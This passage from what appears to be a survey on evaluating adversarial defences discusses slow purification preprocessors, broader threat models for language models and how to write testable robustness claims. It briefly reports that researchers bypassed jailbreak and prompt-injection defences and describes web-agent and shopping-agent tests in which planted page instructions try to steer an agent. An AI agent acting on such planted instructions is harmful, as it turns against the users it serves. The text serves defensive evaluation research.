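Athalye and colleagues reject limits on the attacker's computing power, such as allowing fewer than several thousand attack steps. Räber and colleagues agree that a defence is not robust merely because its gradients are hard to compute. Yet deployed systems often rely on making attacks computationally demanding, as Nasr and colleagues' keyed defence for Gmail is meant to do.

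A slow preprocessor is a poor way to increase the computation an attacker needs. Du and colleagues' attack on DiffPure took 100 steps with 20 random draws each, or 2,000 purifications per image. If the defender makes purification ten times slower, the attack also takes ten times as long, but the defender has to purify every image this slowly, while the attacker does so only for the images worth attacking. In cryptography, by contrast, making a key one bit longer doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost no work for the user.

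Estimates of the computing resources an attack needs can also become outdated quickly. Differentiating through Hill and colleagues' purifier in the usual way fills a graphics card's memory after about 150 of the purifier's 1,500 steps, but checkpointing removed that limit. Gao and colleagues broke random resizing with 200 gradient calculations, after an earlier attack had used 30,000.

A slow defence can hinder evaluators more than real attackers, who may need only one successful image. Tramèr and colleagues ran no further adaptive experiments on one version of ME-Net because it took about a second to process each image. Du and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images. Slow defences therefore tend to face weaker attacks and smaller tests, so their high accuracy deserves more suspicion than that of fast defences.

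A paper can still include the work an attack takes in a claim about deployment, for example that the best known attack needs 50,000 queries per image. It should name the attack, because a better one may need far fewer, and state whether the attacker can reuse the work on other images. It should report this work separately from robust accuracy, which assumes an attacker with enough computing power.

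### Whether broader threat models make tests less decisive

A norm budget leaves out most of what real attackers can do, but allowing more can make progress harder to measure, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position*. With a classifier and a limit of 8/255, everyone can agree on which changes are allowed and whether the label is wrong. With a language model, an attacker may type anything, and researchers have to decide whether the answer is harmful, often using another language model that can itself be wrong or open to attack.

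Rando and colleagues also point out that the strongest attacks on language models often come from people, because text is hard to optimise with gradients. Failed automated attacks are therefore weaker evidence about the worst case than they are for images. And when companies update their models without notice, other researchers may be unable to repeat a test. Rando and colleagues accept that resisting small perturbations is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. They are concerned that researchers have largely failed to solve even this "toy" problem and have moved on to ones that are harder to define.

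Recent attacks on text defences suggest that a broad threat model can still produce clear results. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that one group bypassed 12 defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and prompt injections (instructions planted in material a model reads). Another group bypassed all eight injection defences it tested. Some of these defences had looked robust against fixed attacks.

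That benchmark also has a clear test of success. The attacker can put visible instructions on a web page, and wins if the agent takes a particular action before the defence raises an alarm. In Lin and colleagues' shopping test, which is similarly clear, the attacker wins if the agent picks the attacker's product. In both cases a successful attack is decisive even though the attacker can make visible changes.

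A failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness under a broader threat model, because researchers can try only a smaller share of the attacks it allows. Evaluations of preprocessors meant to remove small noise should therefore keep the norm-bounded test as a minimum, and broader tests should define success in a way that anyone can check. Carlini and colleagues give another reason to keep the norm-bounded test, which is that it measures how far machine vision still falls short of human vision, even where no real attacker would stay within the bound.

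### A claim that a reader can test

Athalye and colleagues give an example of a testable claim that states an accuracy, a norm, a budget and the attacker's access. They also ask researchers to publish every setting of the defence, preferably with code and a trained model. To build *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues selected 211 defence papers with public code but could reproduce only 46. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries and missing instructions.

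For a random preprocessor, the claim also has to include the rule for counting an attack as successful. The claim should state its prediction separately from the evidence, because the designers' own attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. In the following invented example, the designers predict slightly lower accuracy than they measured. A reader can refute the claim with a single attack that leaves accuracy below 40%.

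> No attacker can reduce our accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images below 40% by changing each colour value by at most 8/255. The attacker may know everything except the random draws and may use any amount of computation. We average the class scores over 50 fresh draws, and an attack succeeds if the average gives the wrong label. Our accuracy was 43% when we counted an image as wrong if any of our own attacks succeeded. We used exact gradients, BPDA with the identity and with a learned substitute, transfer attacks and query attacks. Doubling the steps and the draws per step lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and accuracy reached zero at 32/255. The same classifier without the preprocessor was 2% accurate at 8/255. The defended model was 71% accurate against an attacker unaware of the preprocessor. We have published our code, the trained models and all the adversarial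 images.
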